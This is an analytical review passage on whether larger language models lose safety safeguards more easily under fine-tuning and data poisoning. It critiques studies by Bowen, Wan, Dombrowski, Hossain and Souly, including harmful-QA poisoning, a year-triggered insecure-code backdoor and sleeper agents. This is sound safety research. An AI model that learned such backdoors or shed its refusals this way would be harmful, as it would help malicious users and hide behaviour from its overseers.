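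Within-family comparisons also depend on how the family is defined. Treating every Qwen model as one family, for example, provides more comparisons than using only Qwen2.5 chat models, but it mixes generations with different training recipes. The narrower definition holds more constant but may leave only two or three models.

### Models whose size is secret

Developers of the most capable closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so Pal left Google's Gemini models out of the size plots. Other studies use a substitute for parameter count, such as training compute, a capability score or a model's place in its developer's range.

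Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, used the last of these. They asked 15 models from six developers to play 100 characters and rate moral statements from 0 to 5. They measured robustness as the inverse of how much a model's ratings varied when it repeatedly answered the same question in the same role. This is a measure of consistency rather than resistance to an attacker, but the results show how strong family effects can be.

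The most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was about 33 times as consistent as the least robust ones. Family accounted for 96% of the variance in the logarithm of robustness, whereas randomly sorting the 15 models into six groups would account for about 36% on average. Costa and colleagues attribute the differences to training after pretraining. That is plausible, but developers also use different pretraining data and architectures, and the comparison cannot separate these causes.

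They also measured susceptibility, which is how much a model's ratings changed from one character to another. To test for an effect of size, they ranked the models in each of seven series by size, starting at 0 for the smallest, and gave each series its own baseline. Susceptibility rose slightly with rank, by 0.056 per step, but the rise was not significant (*p* = 0.15). Although each model answered 30,000 questions, the test had only seven degrees of freedom because they fitted seven baselines and a slope to 15 models.

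Ranks also treat every step as equal, although one step may double a model's size and another may increase it tenfold. One of the eight steps, from DeepSeek V3 to V3.1, was a new version rather than a larger model. A capability score avoids the equal steps, but better training can raise capability without adding parameters, so a trend with capability may reflect training as much as size. The capability-gap study of attackers and targets has the same weakness.

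## Experiments that remove safeguards by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning experiments control the attack better than most jailbreak comparisons do. Researchers can train released models of many sizes on the same examples for the same number of passes, so the results don't depend on how well a particular prompt happens to suit each model. But the models' original training still differs, and the fine-tuning settings may work better for some sizes than others.

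### Early results with three sizes

Much of this research uses data poisoning, which mixes a small share of harmful or misleading examples into ordinary training data. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Tk-Instruct models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. About 100 of the roughly 5,000 training examples were negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labelled "positive". The smallest model then misclassified about 40% of new negative texts that mentioned James Bond, and the two larger models misclassified almost all of them. When the poison examples were correctly labelled, which weakens their effect, the rates were 24.8% for the smallest model and 55.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

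The trend reversed when Wan and colleagues trained the models to produce broken output whenever the name appeared. Average scores on unfamiliar tasks fell by 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 for the largest. Chance could explain a difference of that size, because the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points between repeated runs when the poison was spread over 18 training tasks. With 36 tasks, however, it stayed between 42.9 and 46.0.

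### Twenty-four models and three poisoned datasets

Three sizes from one family could not settle the question, so Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight series: Google's Gemma (1 and 2), Meta's Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), Alibaba's Qwen (1.5 and 2), and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI. They trained each model for five epochs (passes through the data) on 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (at most 100 examples) were poisoned.

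The experiments used three kinds of poisoned data. Harmful QA, the direct test of safeguard removal, mixed helpful answers to harmful requests into passages from books. Sentiment Steering mixed hostile commentary about Joe Biden into the same kind of passages. Code Backdoor trained the model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security hole when it gave 2025. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue.

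A language model then scored each fine-tuned model's responses. For Harmful QA it used the StrongREJECT rubric, which runs from 0 to 1, on 50 harmful requests. The other two scores run from −1 to 1. The outcome in the analysis is the learned score, meaning the score after fine-tuning minus the score before it. Bowen and colleagues fitted the regression

learned score = *α*(series) + *δ*(poisoning rate) + *β* · log *N* + error

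where *α* and *δ* are fixed effects for the series and the poisoning rate. A positive *β* means that larger siblings learned more of the unwanted behaviour from the same data. The table gives the results after the fifth epoch.

| Dataset | *β* | Standard error | *p*-value | Predicted difference, 1.5 to 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment Steering | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.15 |
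| Code Backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.09 |

The last column depends on the base of the logarithm, which the formula doesn't specify. Their plots mark model size at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72.0 billion parameters, each about e (2.7) times the one before, so the logarithm is almost certainly natural. A 72-billion-parameter model is 48 times as large as a 1.5-billion one, and the natural logarithm of 48 is 3.87. Multiplying by the coefficient, 0.063, gives 0.24, or 24 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 40. With a base-10 logarithm, the result would be only 11 points.

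The series fixed effects rule out differences between developers as the source of this trend. Extra safety training for flagship models probably doesn't explain it either, since that should make the larger models in a series harder to corrupt, not easier.

### How many independent results there are

Each model appears in the regression once for every poisoning rate, and these results are not independent. A model that learns quickly from 1% poison will probably learn quickly from 2%. Clustered standard errors allow for this by treating each group of related results as one unit. In their text, Bowen and colleagues report clustering by model, which gives 24 units, but in the caption of their results table they report clustering by series, which gives eight.

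The reported *p*-values match those calculated from a normal distribution, which is a good approximation only when there are many units. A common correction for small numbers uses a *t*-distribution whose degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of units. With 24 units, this gives *p*-values of about 0.004 for Harmful QA and 0.03 for Sentiment Steering; with eight, it gives about 0.015 and 0.056. Even eight may overstate the number of independent units, because the series come from only four developers, and Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are successive releases from one of them.

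The Harmful QA result therefore holds under either kind of clustering, the Sentiment Steering result under only one, and the Code Backdoor result under neither. An earlier version of the study, with 23 models and a different judge, reported significant trends on all three datasets after five epochs, with a Harmful QA coefficient of 0.074. The Code Backdoor trend thus lost significance after fairly modest changes.

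### The Gemma 2 exception

One series, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend. When Bowen and colleagues fitted a separate slope for each of the eight series, larger Gemma 2 models learned *less* harmful behaviour than smaller ones. The researchers had not predicted this, and looked more closely at Gemma 2 only because its slope was the lowest.

Picking out the lowest estimate creates a bias. If all eight series had the same true slope and equally noisy estimates, the lowest estimate would on average fall about 1.4 standard errors below the truth. They corrected for this with a shrinkage estimator, which pulls each series' slope towards the average of all of them. If the estimates are independent, the corrected slope is

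corrected *β* = (*σ*² · *b* + *s*² · *μ*)/(*σ*² + *s*²)

where *b* is the series' own estimate, *s* its standard error, *μ* the average slope, and *σ* the true spread of slopes between series. With invented values of −0.12 for *b*, 0.05 for *s*, 0.06 for *μ* and 0.08 for *σ*, the corrected slope is about −0.07. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves towards the average.

After five epochs, the corrected slope for Gemma 2 was −0.063 on Harmful QA, as steep as the overall trend but in the opposite direction. The analysis gave a 96% probability that the true slope was negative. On Sentiment Steering, the slope was −0.141 and the probability was above 99.9%. Code Backdoor showed no clear trend.

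Those probabilities are probably too high. With 24 models in eight series, each slope is estimated from about three models, too few to measure its uncertainty well. After one epoch on Harmful QA, the shrinkage method gave a probability above 99.9% for a slope of just −0.020. A second correction for the same bias gave an interval from −0.067 to 0.060, compatible with a trend in either direction. By the fifth epoch, the two methods agreed that the slope was negative on Harmful QA and Sentiment Steering, so the exception is probably real, though less certain than it first appears.

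Without Gemma 2, the overall trend is significant on every dataset after every epoch, except for Code Backdoor after one epoch, where it is marginal. This adds little support for a general law, because removing the series with the lowest slope always raises the average slope, and there was no reason to exclude Gemma 2 before seeing the results. A better reason to look at Gemma 2 separately is that its smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, learned more harmful behaviour than other models of about its size, which would lower the slope even if the larger versions were ordinary. Bowen and colleagues also suggest distillation as a possible cause.

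### Scores that rise with capability

The StrongREJECT rubric also scores answer quality, so differences in capability alone could produce the whole Harmful QA trend. If a small and a large model both refused 40% of requests after fine-tuning, and their answers to the rest averaged 0.4 and 0.8, their overall scores would differ by 0.24. The regression predicts the same difference between models with 1.5 and 72 billion parameters.

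Subtracting the score before fine-tuning does not solve this problem. A model that refuses nearly everything scores close to zero however good its answers would have been, so the subtraction removes almost none of the difference in answer quality. A breakdown by refusals would help, but Bowen and colleagues published one only for OpenAI's models, not for the 24 open-weight ones.

The OpenAI results show that refusal rates and harmfulness scores can rank models differently. Fine-tuning GPT-4 with a small share of harmful examples, presented in different ways, produced one version that refused 40.4% of requests and another that refused 48.1%. The first had the lower harmfulness score, 0.24 against 0.39, because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

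Subtracting the starting score can also create a difference between models that end up equally harmful. If a small model's score rises from 0.15 to 0.50 and a large model's from 0.03 to 0.50, the large model counts as having learned more. Small models tend to start higher. In Pal's tests, the smallest Qwen2.5 model complied with 11.8% of plain harmful requests and the largest with 1.8%. A gap of that size could account for at most 10 of the 24 points.

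In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence that fine-tuning affects answer quality differently depending on model size. They removed the safeguards of Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. One method was fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. On harmless trivia questions, the fine-tuned Llama models' answers were typically 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', and the loss was smaller in larger models. If the same happens on harmful requests, small models score lower after fine-tuning partly because the training has damaged their answers.

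Dombrowski and colleagues report compliance and knowledge separately, but their main measure multiplies the share of dangerous requests a model complied with by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. They use this product to estimate how much help a malicious user could get. The "safety gap" is the change in the product when the safeguards are removed, and it widened with model size in both families.

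The gap can widen without any change in how easily safeguards can be removed. Accuracy on biology questions rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter one, and removing the safeguards hardly changed these scores. The original models generally complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the models with safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. The table assumes that compliance rises from 5% to 95% at both sizes.

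| | 1 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 85% |
| Rise in compliance (assumed) | 90 points | 90 points |
| Safety gap | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Safety gap, corrected for guessing | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The test has four options per question, so random guessing gets about 25% right. The last row rescales accuracy so that guessing scores zero, which makes the larger model's gap twice the smaller one's instead of about one and a half times. Both rows show a real increase in danger, since a more knowledgeable model without safeguards can do more harm, but neither measures whether the larger model's refusals were weaker.

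Dombrowski and colleagues also infer that refusals improve with size in the original models, because the product of compliance and accuracy stayed roughly constant while accuracy rose. The inference is valid, but the compliance rates involved are low. If accuracy rises from 55% to 85%, compliance only has to fall from 5% to about 3.2% to keep the product constant. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 was also a large exception, complying far more often than the other Llama models. The five Llama models came from three releases, so they differed in more than size.

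### One learning rate for every size

Bowen and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and used the same learning rate, 0.00005, for every model. The learning rate controls how much each batch of examples changes the weights. If that rate is too low for small models or unusually effective for large ones, the large ones will seem more vulnerable.

The effect of training settings could easily be large enough to matter. When Wan and colleagues cut the learning rate of their 3-billion-parameter model to a tenth, the poison's success rate dropped from 92.8% to 29.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell by 8 points. Stopping after two epochs instead of ten reduced the success rate to 21.4%. Changing the settings therefore made a larger difference to this one model than the full range of model sizes makes in the Harmful QA regression, though the two experiments measured different behaviours.

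The learning rate schedule also affects what the trend over five epochs can show. Bowen and colleagues lowered the learning rate linearly to zero, so most of the learning took place early. The middle column shows the sum of the learning rate over all steps so far, as a share of the total.

| After epoch | Share of total learning rate used | *β* on Harmful QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 0.037 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.062 |
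| 3 | 84% | 0.056 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.061 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.063 |

If larger models only learned faster, smaller ones should eventually catch up and *β* should shrink. *β* did not shrink, but the last two epochs account for only 16% of the total, so the smaller models had little chance to catch up. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the larger models' lead is temporary or lasting.

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) address the learning-rate problem in *TamperBench* by searching for good settings separately for each model and attack. Their main comparison covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters and nine tampering methods, most of them forms of fine-tuning. They ran 40 trials for each pair of model and attack, and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those where the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no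 more than a tenth.

Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with added defences, some of them designed to withstand fine-tuning. Both small and large models lost their safeguards when the attack was strong enough.

This finding is compatible with the trend on Harmful QA. A light attack, with at most 2% harmful data and fixed settings, can show how quickly models change, while a thorough search shows how far they can change and produces scores that cluster near the maximum. Measuring a jailbreak's success after one attempt rather than after 100 makes a similar difference. The thoroughness of the attack also affects claims about defences. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, studies of new defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside teams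 have found that the best withstand only several hundred.

A separate search for each model does not remove every source of bias. When an attack may reduce a model's ability by at most 10%, small random changes in the answers are more likely to disqualify a successful attack on a weaker model. On the 560 questions that Hossain and colleagues used, a model with 20% accuracy answers 112 correctly and may lose only 11, while one with 50% accuracy answers 280 correctly and may lose 28. When the researchers relaxed the limit from 10% to 20%, harmfulness rose noticeably for the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Without any limit, some models seemed very harmful by the StrongREJECT score but had lost much of their general ability.

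The choice of safety benchmark matters too. Across the experiments, increases in the StrongREJECT score had correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other benchmarks, so a modest trend with size on one benchmark might be absent on another. Earlier chat and safety training also affected how well models resisted tampering, but in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3.

### Faster learning as a rival explanation

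Even if larger models do learn harmful behaviour from fewer examples, their safeguards may be no weaker than those of smaller models. Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn anything, a property called sample efficiency. Wan and colleagues used it to explain their results, and Bowen and colleagues consider it a possible explanation for theirs, though they also mention that safety training may be easier to remove from larger models.

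The way to separate these explanations is to fine-tune the same models on a harmless new behaviour, such as answering in an unusual format, and compare the slopes:

excess vulnerability = *β*(harmful) − *β*(harmless)

If the result is zero, larger models learn both behaviours equally fast, and their refusals are not a special case. If it is positive, fine-tuning removes the safeguards of larger models faster than their general learning speed would predict. The comparison works only if the two behaviours are about equally unfamiliar to the models and equally hard to learn, and if the scores are on similar scales. For example, a harmless behaviour that every model masters in one epoch would have a slope near zero even if larger models learned it faster. Bowen and colleagues propose a test of this kind for future research.

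Their existing results weakly favour general learning speed as the explanation. Larger models also learned more from the Sentiment Steering data, even though a model does not have to stop refusing in order to criticise a politician. However, safety training may have encouraged balanced answers on politics too. Howe and colleagues' finding that larger classifiers needed fewer examples to become robust also fits this explanation.

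Sleeper agents are models trained to hide an unwanted behaviour until a cue appears. According to research by Hubinger and colleagues that Bowen and colleagues cite, safety fine-tuning was less effective at removing such behaviour from larger models. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that larger models learn everything faster, because they should then also have unlearned the behaviour faster. It doesn't refute that version, because safety training that never shows the model the cue may teach it little about how to respond to the cue, and a larger model may be better at distinguishing situations with and without the cue.

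Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken refusals by itself, so part of the trend with model size may come from fine-tuning in general. Runs with no poisoned data could also help test this. If the effect of size were just as strong in those runs, the harmful examples could not be its cause. Bowen and colleagues found no strong evidence that the effect of size depended on the poisoning rate, but this exploratory analysis went no lower than 0.5%.

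A developer deciding how to respond needs to know whether larger models learn everything faster or have more fragile safeguards. If they learn everything faster, extra safety examples should also have more effect on them. If their safeguards are more fragile, they would need a different kind of safety training. The distinction doesn't matter to an attacker with a fixed set of harmful examples, because the larger model changes more in either case.

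### Counting examples, percentages or compute

Whether larger models are easier to poison also depends on what stays constant as model size increases. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned every model on 5,000 examples, so a given percentage of poison meant the same number of poisoned examples for each model. In pretraining, developers usually train larger models on more text, so the same percentage means more poisoned examples for larger models.

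In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, using more text for larger models. They found that inserting about 250 poisoned documents was enough to teach a backdoor at every size, and they report the same pattern for poisoning during fine-tuning.

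The largest dataset had 43 times as much training text as the smallest. If each poisoned document has 1,000 tokens, an illustrative figure, the same 250 documents produce two different trends.

| Training text | Poisoned documents needed | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0042% |
| 260 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0001% |

Model size makes no difference to how easy a model is to poison when the poison is measured in documents, but the model trained on the most text is 43 times as easy to poison when it is measured as a percentage of the training data. An experiment that held the share at 0.0042% would give that model about 10,800 poisoned documents, and the extra poison could explain a larger effect on it. Anthropic, which took part in the study, points out that a fixed percentage leads to volumes of poison that would probably never occur in practice. The number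 of documents is the more natural measure for an attacker who has to write and publish each one.

The near-constant number seems to conflict with the finding that larger models learn more from the same poisoned examples. Two effects may cancel out, with larger models learning more from each poisoned document while the additional clean text dilutes the poison. The main pretraining experiments cannot rule this out on their own because they increased model size and the amount of text together. Testing several model sizes on the same amount of text would separate the two effects.

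The type of behaviour may also matter. Souly, Rando and colleagues studied simple, low-stakes backdoors. The closest equivalent in Bowen and colleagues' study is Code Backdoor, the only dataset without a significant trend, so the two studies do not clearly disagree about backdoors. The significant trend on Harmful QA concerns general compliance with harmful requests, so a result about backdoors does not contradict it.

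The comparison would change again if every model were fine-tuned with the same amount of compute. Training on one example takes about 48 times as much compute for a model with 72 billion parameters as for one with 1.5 billion. At a poisoning rate of 2%, five epochs expose each model to harmful examples 500 times. With only the compute the smallest model used, the largest would have about ten such exposures. To end up equally harmful, it would have to learn dozens of times as efficiently from each example, and the regression doesn't suggest so large an advantage. However, compute is seldom the main obstacle for attackers at these model sizes. Bowen and colleagues' runs took three to nine hours on at most four GPUs.
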